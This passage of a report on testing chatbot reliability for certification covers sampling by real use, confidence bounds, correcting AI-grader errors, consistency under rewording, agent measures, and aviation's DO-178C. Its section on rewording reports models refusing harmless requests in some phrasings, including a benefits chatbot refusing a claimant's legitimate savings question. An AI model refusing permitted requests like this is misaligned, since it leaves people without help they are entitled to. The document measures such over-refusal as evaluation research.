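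The profile is also specific to the office. A second office whose questions split 50%, 30% and 20% would have a failure rate of 2.85% with the same chatbot. A certificate that gave a failure rate without the profile it was based on would therefore be of little use to that office.

Real operational profiles are scarce, so *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which calculates reliability from such profiles, has to use benchmark datasets instead. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one of the paper's reading tests and 55.2% on another, so its overall score depends heavily on the assumed mix. The benefits office could start with records of its telephone calls and then run a small pilot, since people may ask a chatbot things they would not ask an adviser. It would need to remove names and other personal details before adding the questions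 to a suite.

Some evidence suggests that basing tests on real use is worth the effort. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, all at OpenAI, took conversations between people and an earlier model, cut them off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. They measured the rates of various kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and compared them with the rates after the new model's release. They made the same comparison using prompts chosen because they had provoked misbehaviour before. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the ordinary conversations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while the provocative prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

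Predicting the rates themselves was harder. On average, the method did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000, which was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attributed most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the live one. A laboratory that tested the benefits chatbot without its live search of the rules would risk the same kind of error.

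Stress tests remain necessary for things that ordinary users rarely do. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) found that the prompts in public safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to ordinary chatbot conversations. The prompts are clearly a bad sample of everyday use. They may still resemble real attacks, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. So the benefits standard needs a sample of real use for its failure rate and a separate stress test for rare dangers, and the laboratory should never add the two scores together.

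### Languages, dialects and groups of users

A sample that matches real use will contain few people from small groups. Suppose that 5% of claimants write English as a second language, and that the chatbot gives them wrong answers 8% of the time and everyone else 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is 1.35%, which looks respectable but doesn't show the difference between the groups. To find it, the laboratory has to test extra questions from the smaller group and report that group's failure rate separately.

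HateCheck gives seven target groups 421 template cases each, identical except for the group's name. One research model got between 69% and 74% of the cases right for six of the groups but only 34.9% for women. CheckList found a gender bias in a model that was given statements like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly picked the man in 89.1% of these cases. When the sexes were reversed, it wrongly picked the woman in only 3.2%.

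Covering more languages takes more than translation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages. It had to drop its tests of reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages, and adapt its spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. Native-speaking experts wrote all 36,582 cases by hand, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). Few standards committees could afford to commission that much work for every product.

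Even for language identification, one of the simplest tasks in the field, nobody yet knows how large a suite should be. Davenport rejects the naive plan of testing a set number of samples, each a set number of words long, with both numbers depending on how many languages are on the list. He can tell English from French in five words, but American and British English are much harder to separate, and many sentences would be identical in both, so no single length suits both pairs. He adds that the samples should be sentences that people wrote and that the system did not train on, which makes rare languages harder still to test. His working group had no answer in September 2025 and was inviting suggestions.

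A committee could set the sample length for each pair at the length native speakers need to tell the two apart reliably. This would be fair to the system, but it would require a study of human readers for every difficult pair.

Wording varies within a language too. Zhao cites an experiment in which reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The benefits suite should therefore include several real versions of each common question, misspellings included, in roughly the proportions in which claimants write them.

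### Keeping the suite in order

Each item in a suite needs a record, because items go out of date. TSNLP stored every item in a database with its author, date and identification number, the grammatical point it tested and any points it assumed. CORDIS's *Test Suites for NLP Applications*, the EU's summary of the project, mentions another advantage, that testers can swap in new items on the same point if developers start tuning their products to the old ones. The benefits office would also record the rule behind each answer. If the government raised the savings limit from £8,000 to £10,000, the office could then find every affected question, have two officers write new answers and issue a new version of the suite.

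Zhao recommends recording the versions of the system, the operational profile and the grading method separately. Otherwise, a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% might reflect a better chatbot or only more lenient grading. The laboratory can check which by running the old and new suites on the same version of the chatbot.

*TEL'M* (Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac, 2024) lists recurring faults in published tests of language models. Testers use cases unlike the intended use, use too few cases, or give no margin of error. They also leave out details needed to repeat the work and do not report how good their answer key is. A standard could require test reports to address each of these faults.

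A standard already covers much of this record-keeping. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), known as TS 42119-2, requires testers of AI systems to follow the existing international standards for software testing, one for the test process and another for the documents. Under its risk-based approach, testers list what could go wrong, rank each risk by likelihood and severity, and choose tests to match. The standard adds checks on the data behind a model and tests of the model itself to the usual stages of software testing, and it calls for testers to repeat the model tests periodically once the system is in use.

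Under this approach the benefits office would write many questions about the risk of turning away eligible people. That is sensible, but the suite would no longer match the operational profile, so the laboratory would have to reweight the results before quoting a failure rate. TS 42119-2 is a process standard, so two laboratories could both follow it and report failure rates of 4.2% and 1.2% for the same invented chatbot. The committee therefore has to write the operational profile, and the rule for weighting by it, into its own standard.

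## Measuring the failure rate

Suppose that the benefits chatbot answers 100 test questions without a serious failure (all figures for the benefits office are illustrative). A chatbot that seriously fails on 1% of questions would still do this about 37% of the time. The laboratory needs to know how many questions the chatbot must answer without a serious failure before luck is no longer a plausible explanation, and what to conclude if it does fail on some.

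### How much a clean run proves

If a system fails on a share p of questions, it handles one question correctly with probability 1 − p, and n unrelated questions in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually tolerate a 5% chance of being misled, so the laboratory sets

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and solves for n, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For a failure rate of 1%, that is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the laboratory needs 299 questions without a failure to support a rate below 1%. For 0.1% it needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answers. A rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests, which is why aviation cannot rely on testing alone for its rarest failures.

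A chatbot that fails on exactly 1% of questions has a 5% chance of answering 299 questions without a failure. If its maker can run ten fresh tests and submit the best result, that chance rises to about 40%, so a standard has to count every attempt.

A clean run of 299 is also a harsh test for a good product. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.4% would pass only 30% of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures gives the same protection against bad chatbots and is much fairer to good ones:

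| Questions | Failures allowed | Chance that a chatbot with a 1% failure rate passes | Chance that one with a 0.4% rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 30% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 54% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 5% | 75% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 3% | 99% |

### When the test finds failures

Suppose the laboratory draws 3,000 questions at random from the operational profile, asks each in a separate conversation, and finds 12 serious failures. The measured rate is 0.4%, but the true rate could be higher because the laboratory may have drawn an easy set of questions.

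To find out how much higher the true rate could be, the assessor tries possible values. If the true rate were 0.5%, the laboratory would expect 15 failures and would see 12 or fewer about 27% of the time, so 0.5% is plausible. At 0.6%, it would expect 18 failures and would see 12 or fewer about 9% of the time. The chance falls to 5% at a rate of roughly 0.65%, which is the upper confidence bound. This is the exact binomial method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the laboratory repeated the campaign many times with new questions and recalculated the bound each time, the bound would lie above the true rate in at least 95% of the campaigns.

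With a bound of 0.65%, the chatbot meets a pass mark of 1% but not one of 0.5%, even though its measured rate is below both. It would have met the 0.5% mark with 8 or fewer serious failures in 3,000 questions.

A chatbot whose true failure rate is 0.4% deserves to pass at 0.5%, but 3,000 questions cannot distinguish the two rates. The test would need roughly 30,000 questions to give such a chatbot an 80% chance of passing. A maker whose product is close to the limit therefore has to pay for a bigger test or improve the product, and both seem reasonable. Statisticians call calculating the required number of questions a power analysis. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends doing one. The network includes the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States.

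Many published evaluations use a simpler method based on the bell curve. For the chatbot, it gives an upper bound of 0.59%, which is too low. The method breaks down when there are no failures, because it puts the bound at 0% whether the test had ten questions or ten thousand. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve). The chatbot's test shows that even 3,000 questions may not be enough if only a dozen produce failures.

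The paper recommends the Wilson interval and Bayesian intervals over Clopper–Pearson, which tends to be wider than necessary. That is sensible advice for research, but the extra width is useful for a certificate. After 299 answers with no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound on the failure rate is 0.90%. A chatbot with that failure rate would produce such a run nearly 7% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% bound should allow.

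Some methods are much more cautious. Cybenko and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any failure rate and so doesn't take advantage of failures being rare. It requires 738 questions to estimate a rate to within 5 percentage points (they write 10, but that would take only 185). Supporting the chatbot's bound of 0.65% would take nearly 250,000 questions instead of 3,000.

The exact bound also assumes a simple random sample. If the laboratory tested equal numbers of each type of question and reweighted the results, it must calculate a separate uncertainty for each type and combine them with the same weights.

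### Questions that resemble each other

Test suites often contain groups of related questions. The benefits suite might contain ten questions about savings held jointly with a partner, and a chatbot that applies the rule incorrectly could fail most of them. Those ten results then provide less information about the failure rate than results from ten unrelated questions.

Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, which is 0 if knowing one result in a group doesn't help predict the others and 1 if all the results in a group are always the same. A test of n questions in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ, gives as much information as a test of n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) unrelated questions. If the 3,000 questions come in groups of ten and the correlation is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so they count as about 1,070. The measured rate is still 0.4%, but the upper bound rises from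 0.65% to about 0.9%, and the chatbot only just meets the 1% threshold. At a correlation of 0.3, the bound would be almost exactly 1%.

Correlations of this size do occur. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found values between 0.09 and 0.20 for their twelve best models on sets of four closely related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared the margins of error for three published tests with and without allowing for groups of related questions. In a mathematics test that puts each of 250 problems in ten languages, allowing for groups made the margin 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. In a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, it made the margin 3.05 times as large, so those questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 unrelated ones.

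A laboratory should estimate the correlation from its own results where it can, but 12 failures are too few for a good estimate. The standard could set a cautious default value or require one question per group.

Repeated answers to the same question are the most extreme kind of group. If the laboratory asked 300 questions ten times each, it would have 3,000 answers but would still have tested only 300 questions. In an example Miller gives, where the questions range evenly from impossible to easy, asking each one twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, just to make the results steadier. This can change the score itself, and claimants would not be using the chatbot at that setting.

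*New Report*, a summary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the success rate on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", the success rate on the wider population of similar questions. A laboratory can determine benchmark accuracy almost exactly by repeating the test often enough. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the test contains only some of the questions that people might ask. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence doesn't show a difference in generalized accuracy.

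A conformity test needs the generalized figure, because claimants will ask questions beyond those the laboratory tested. A maker could easily quote the narrower margin, which covers only the tested questions, so the standard should state which one it requires.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty. In NIST's trial with 22 models and three benchmarks, it often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions. A maker whose system narrowly failed would have a strong incentive to dispute those assumptions, so a standard may do better to use simple averages.

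### When the grader is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. Suppose instead that the laboratory uses an AI grader, which flags 200 of 10,000 answers, or 2%, as failures. Tests against human judgement show that it catches 90% of real failures and clears 99% of good answers. The 1% of good answers that it wrongly flags are false alarms, and because nearly all the answers are good, these add up. The correction is

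true failure rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

which gives (2% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or about 1.1%. Counting confirms it. With 112 real failures, the grader would catch 101 of them and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,888 good answers, making 200. Half of the flags are false.

If the grader cleared only 98% of good answers, it would flag 200 of 10,000 answers from a flawless chatbot, so the same 200 flags would be no evidence of failures. The share of failures the grader catches matters much less here. If it fell from 90% to 80% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, the corrected failure rate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.3%.

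In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, and researchers now apply it to AI graders. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it in terms of failure rates, as above. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways an answer can be flagged, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader itself.

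That uncertainty can be larger than the failure rate the laboratory wants to measure. If people had checked the grader on 500 good answers and found 5 false alarms, its measured false-alarm rate would be 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. The chatbot's corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 1.9%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the grader is only slightly better than chance, because the formula's denominator is then close to zero.

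The share of failures that the grader catches is hard to measure when failures are rare. A random sample of 500 answers from a chatbot that fails 1% of the time would contain about five failures, too few to show whether the grader catches 90% of failures or 60%. The laboratory has to add known failures, perhaps from earlier versions of the chatbot, and assume that the new version's mistakes are no harder to spot.

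A better plan might be for people to read every flagged answer, to remove false alarms, and a sample of the answers the grader cleared. The sample would have to be large. If the grader cleared 2,940 of 3,000 answers and three of the cleared answers were serious failures, people would need to read nearly two-thirds of the 2,940 for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. For a suite of this size, two benefits officers may as well read every answer and use the AI grader to check their work.

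### What AI graders get right and wrong

Many evaluations would be too expensive without AI graders, and some of these graders are good. *Humanity's First Exam* used one to grade its 58,752 answers. A different model then reviewed a sample of the answers marked wrong, one for each of the 1,492 combinations of model and question that had at least one such answer. The results, weighted to represent all of the roughly 5,500 answers marked wrong, suggest that only 3% of them might be correct or defensible. The review did not include answers marked correct, so it can't show how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

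*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) checked GPT-5.4 against human labels on a different task, deciding whether two comments on a scientific paper make the same point. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 matching pairs (87.1%) and 91 of the 94 non-matching pairs (96.8%). A grader that passed 96.8% of good answers would wrongly flag 3.2% of a perfect chatbot's answers, so it could not support a standard with a maximum failure rate of 1% unless people checked the answers it flagged.

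*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that AI graders of agents that carry out transactions with customers caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It concludes that a grader's report of 0% failures puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some of the conversations. A laboratory using such a grader could report no failures in 299 answers from a chatbot that failed far more than 1% of the time.

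The instructions given to the grader can change the measured failure rate substantially. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected six models' replies to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them with twelve versions of the instructions, all using the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies graded as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although the replies were the same each time. For GPT-4.1, the range was only 3.2% to 5.2%. Grades for copyright cases varied by far the most, presumably because people would disagree about them too.

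Zhang had no human labels, so nobody can tell which version of the instructions was the most accurate. There also seems to be no general method for writing good ones. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 sets of grading instructions on features such as length, layout and the role assigned to the grader. None of these features consistently made different grader models agree more. A committee that wants to allow AI graders should therefore specify the model and the exact instructions, and require a new check against human graders whenever either changes.

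High agreement between two graders can also mislead. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had two AI graders from different companies mark 250 replies. The graders agreed on 95.2% of the replies, and one marked 21 as unsafe while the other marked 19. These figures imply that, of the 26 replies at least one grader called unsafe, they agreed on only 14. Under the benefits standard's rule, which allows disagreement on a tenth of such answers, the committee would have had to clarify its wording and restart the grading.

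Test suites can also contain errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites an audit of τ-bench, the test in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the answer key or ambiguous instructions. With the faulty tasks removed, the agents' measured accuracy rose significantly.

### Right once, or right every time

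Two chatbots can have the same failure rate and behave differently. Suppose one always gets the same 2% of the benefits questions wrong and the rest right, while the other has a 2% chance of getting any question wrong each time someone asks it. If the laboratory asks every question eight times, the first chatbot will get 98% of the questions right all eight times, while the second will do so for only about 85%.

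It isn't obvious which chatbot is worse. The steady one misleads every claimant in certain circumstances, even if they ask again, but its maker can find and fix the faulty answers. The erratic one may give opposite answers to two neighbours in identical circumstances, and its maker has no particular question to fix. NIST found a similar contrast between two tasks on which models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent across repeated attempts at the same problem but did much better on some problems than on others. When judging whether arguments were logically valid, they varied more across repeated attempts at the same question.

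*Humanity's First Exam* measured consistency in 18 current models, using questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 136 sets of four questions, and the questions within a set need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate how often a model would get all four questions in a set right four times each, which means 16 correct answers out of 16.

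The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but met the stricter requirement for only 86% of the sets on average. Small differences between models on a single try became large under this requirement. GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

Some of that drop occurs simply because more answers give more chances for an error. If every answer from GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, only about 70% of the sets would have got through 16 answers without an error. It did much better because its failures were concentrated on a few questions. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

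These scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Errors in interpreting images also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and such errors matter little to an office whose claimants use text. On the text-only sets, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. People who attempted one question from each set were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models, but nobody tested whether people could answer correctly 16 times in a row.

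The study shows that a consistency score needs a precise description. A requirement of 16 correct answers is much harder to meet than one of four, so a certificate of consistency has to include the number of repeats and rewordings, and it should also include the model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon met the strict requirement for 80.5% of the sets when set to think at length, and for 63.1% when set to think briefly. If an office bought the chatbot because of the higher score and then chose the cheaper setting, that score would no longer apply.

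For the benefits standard, the average failure rate should come first, since it determines how many claimants get a wrong answer. A separate limit on inconsistency would protect the two neighbours.

### Small changes in wording

Repeating a question exactly shows how much a system's answers vary by chance, but not how they change when people phrase the question differently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes three scores for a set of rewordings: the share of questions a system gets right in every wording, the average over all wordings, and the share it gets right in at least one. Suppose the benefits chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right in every wording, 6 right in half of their wordings, and 4 right in none. The three scores are 90%, 93% and 96%. A test with one wording per question would probably give a score near 93%, without revealing the six questions the chatbot gets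 right only in some wordings.

Researchers have studied this most closely for refusals. Zhou and colleagues took 370 harmful requests and produced four other versions of each, including a paraphrase, a Chinese translation and a mixture of the two languages. The average refusal rate across five models was between 75% and 82% for every version, but replies to individual requests changed between versions. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests that got a safe reply in the original wording got an unsafe one in some other version. With 250 harmless requests, the models answered the original but refused another version in 6% to 18% of cases.

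When Zhou and colleagues instead put the original wording to two of the models five times, none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe. Repetition alone would have made these models look perfectly stable. In other models, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that decisions to refuse flipped between runs for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0, the least random setting, and for 19.4% at temperature 1. A laboratory therefore needs to test with both repeated and reworded requests.

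Two systems with the same refusal rate can also differ in how consistently they refuse. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested eight older or smaller models on about 10,000 harmless prompts, arranged in groups of near-equivalents. The study scored each refusal by how badly it clashed with the most similar prompts that the model had accepted. Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, but 41% of Mistral's refusals were seriously inconsistent by this measure, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The scoring uses the model's internal word probabilities, which a laboratory may not be able to get from every maker. The laboratory could instead count the pairs of near-equivalent prompts in which a system answers one and refuses the other.

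The problem persists in newer models. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and other recent systems on requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. In 25% of its sets of five paraphrases, some versions got a safe response and others did not.

A benefits chatbot will receive few such requests, but it could well answer "I forgot to report my savings, what should I do?" and refuse "Will I get done for fraud over my savings?" The standard would record the refusal as a non-answer, but the laboratory would miss it if the suite included only the first wording.

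Rewordings are hard to write well because a small slip can change the right answer. For example, changing "£8,000 in savings" to "over £8,000" puts a person above the office's limit. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 sets of questions and discarded 115 for faults including ambiguous wording, wrong answers and variants that altered the task. A benefits officer should check every rewording against the rules before the laboratory counts a changed answer as a failure.

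### Systems that act

An agent's failures are harder to summarise, because it can reach the right result through dangerous actions. If the benefits office let its chatbot submit claims, the laboratory would have to check the chatbot's actions as well as what it told the claimant. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole course of a task, since most of an agent's failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. It also recommends testing whether an agent can recover from a mistake and whether people can keep control of the agent.

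*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* sets out twelve measures under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It measures consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate over five runs of the same task. An agent that succeeds all five times scores 1, and one that succeeds four times scores 0.36. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent, so the score can't be interpreted without the success rate.

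The study measures robustness by comparing an agent's success under normal conditions with its success when tools break down, data changes format or someone rewords the instructions. It measures predictability by checking whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Reliable confidence estimates would be valuable in a benefits office, where a chatbot could pass a claimant to an adviser when its confidence was low.

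The study applied these measures to 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved only a little, while accuracy had risen much faster. The models rarely had trouble coping with broken tools, but many still had trouble when the instructions were reworded, though the newest generally did somewhat better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task.

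The study reports many measures but uses few tasks, which limits the evidence. It had 26 airline tasks left after removing the faulty ones, and by the zero-failure rule, even an agent that completed all 26 would only have shown a failure rate below about 11%. An agent that completed all 165 tasks in the other benchmark could at most have shown a rate below about 1.8%. Running each task five times measures consistency better but does not add to the number of tasks.

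The study leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that does something catastrophic 1% of the time but otherwise behaves well could still have a good average. If the benefits chatbot starts to submit claims, withdrawing someone's existing claim by mistake should be added to the serious failures that its standard already counts separately.

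## How aviation handles failures too rare to test for

A test of 3,000 questions showed, with 95% confidence, that the benefits chatbot seriously fails in fewer than 0.65% of conversations (all figures for the chatbot are illustrative). Aircraft makers have to show that some failures will happen less than once in a billion hours of flight, and no test could run long enough to do that. Airliners are extremely safe, so people who want numerical limits for AI often cite aviation as a model. But nobody measures the failure rate of an aircraft's software to show that it meets the billion-hour limit.

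### A limit for each class of failure

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures of an aircraft's systems by their consequences and allows the worse ones a lower probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, gives these limits:

| Class | Typical consequence | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience for passengers | No limit |
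| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Under the last limit, nobody expects the failure to happen even once in the working lives of all the aircraft of one type. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. They consider the limit reasonable because an aircraft has many systems whose failure could destroy it, and the risks add up.

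For hardware, engineers can calculate failure rates too low to measure by combining higher rates that they can measure. If three pumps each fail once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A laboratory can measure the failure rate of one pump in a few months. But the FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof. The manufacturer must also justify its assumptions and data and show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

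This method doesn't work for software, because software doesn't wear out. A fault in a program is there from the first day, and every copy has it. Three computers running the same program will all give the same wrong output when an input triggers the fault, so the second and third add no protection against it.

### Why testing falls short

Under the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. One aircraft flying nonstop would need about 342,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) puts the number of commercial jets in service worldwide at 27,012. If they all ran the same software and flew day and night, they would need nearly 13 years.

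In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for a way round this. They first considered extrapolation, in which programmers test a program, fix each bug they find, plot how the failure rate falls and use the curve to estimate the rate after the last fix. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the improvement continued at the same pace in a system that handles ten inputs a second, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the curve predicted one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

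Reliability may also improve more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total hours of testing grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

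Butler and Finelli also considered having three teams write the program separately, with a vote to decide the output. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. But people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would.

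Better programmers might avoid this, but a test could not confirm that they had. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume the versions fail independently and rate the system hundreds of times safer than it is.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. Under their formula, a program known only to have run for a certain time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion more hours would require observing a billion first. Any greater confidence has to come from beliefs held before the test began.

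A good record with earlier products could add only a little confidence that a new one will be ultra-reliable. If a company has used the same method on ten products and all ten proved ultra-reliable, the chance that the next one will be too is 11/12, or about 92%, by the formula (n + 1) / (n + 2). This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody knows how to measure that resemblance in software.

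### What DO-178C requires

Regulators use a process standard for aircraft software, and the current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011. The aircraft's safety assessment first gives each piece of software a level, from A if its failure could be catastrophic to E if its failure would not affect safety. The developer must then meet 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Someone other than the developer must do the checking for 33 of the Level A objectives.

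Many of the objectives concern tracing. Developers must link each requirement for the aircraft to software requirements, and link those to the code that implements them and the tests that check it. The links must also work backwards, so that an inspector can pick any line of code and find out why it is there.

Structural coverage shows whether the tests have exercised all of the code. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

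A 1993 accident in Warsaw shows how this testing works and what its limits are. An Airbus A320 overran the runway, partly because its ground spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late. They were designed to deploy only when both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. To meet the Level A rule, a tester would check this condition with weight on both struts, on the left one only and on the right one only. Software that followed the requirement would pass all three tests and still delay deployment as it did in Warsaw.

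Coverage is even less informative for a neural network. Ordinary software contains decisions that a tester can list, but a network runs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. One question to the benefits chatbot might run almost every line of the model's code without revealing anything about its answer to the next question.

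### The mistaken figure for software

A table on the website of Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, lists a failure rate of one in a billion next to DO-178C's Level A. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) also matches the levels to hourly rates, as a rough guide for AI designers, but warns that DO-178C does not endorse such figures. Many people have concluded from tables like these that the standard certifies software to one failure in a billion hours.

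According to Daniels and Tudor, aviation's software standard, DO-178C, says that developing software to a given assurance level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". It also says that the available methods for predicting software reliability did not give trustworthy results. *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (Daniels, 2024) quotes ARP4754B, the companion standard for whole aircraft systems, which also denies any direct correlation between assurance levels and numerical probabilities.

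When a failure is classed as catastrophic, engineers must meet two separate requirements. They must show by calculation that random hardware breakdowns will cause the failure less than once in a billion hours, and they must develop the software to Level A to keep out design errors. The two are easy to confuse because a table that lists the hardware failure rate beside the software level makes them look equivalent.

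Daniels and Tudor defend the arrangement on its record. They count no airliner lost in passenger service because software developed under DO-178B, the 1992 version, or its successor failed to carry out its requirements. This count excludes accidents like the one in Warsaw and the two 737 MAX crashes, where the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe.

Littlewood and Strigini were less satisfied, writing in 1993 that the authorities seemed to demand a very low failure probability and then accept insufficient evidence because nobody could prove that the requirement was met. In a 2011 newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complained that the industry still had little hard evidence about which practices worked, and that nobody was even recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

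### Why the process may work

If certifiers never measure the failure rate, the good record needs an explanation. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that the process gives people grounds to believe that the software contains no dangerous faults at all. Let p be the probability that this belief is right, and let q be the chance that the software fails on any one flight if the belief is wrong. Then

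chance of no failure in n flights = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second part shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first part stays the same. If p is 99%, the chance of a million flights without a failure is at least 99%, however large q is. But software that certainly has a fault and fails on average once in 100,000 flights has almost no chance of completing a million flights without a failure.

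Flight tests then add evidence to cover the possibility that there is a fault. Suppose certifiers are 90% sure that the software has no faults, and it has completed 1,000 flights without failure. Even with the most pessimistic value of q, the chance that it will complete the next 9,000 without failure is about 93%. Someone who began with no opinion and used Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula would put the chance at 10%. Nearly all of the confidence comes from the certifiers' initial belief that the software has no faults.

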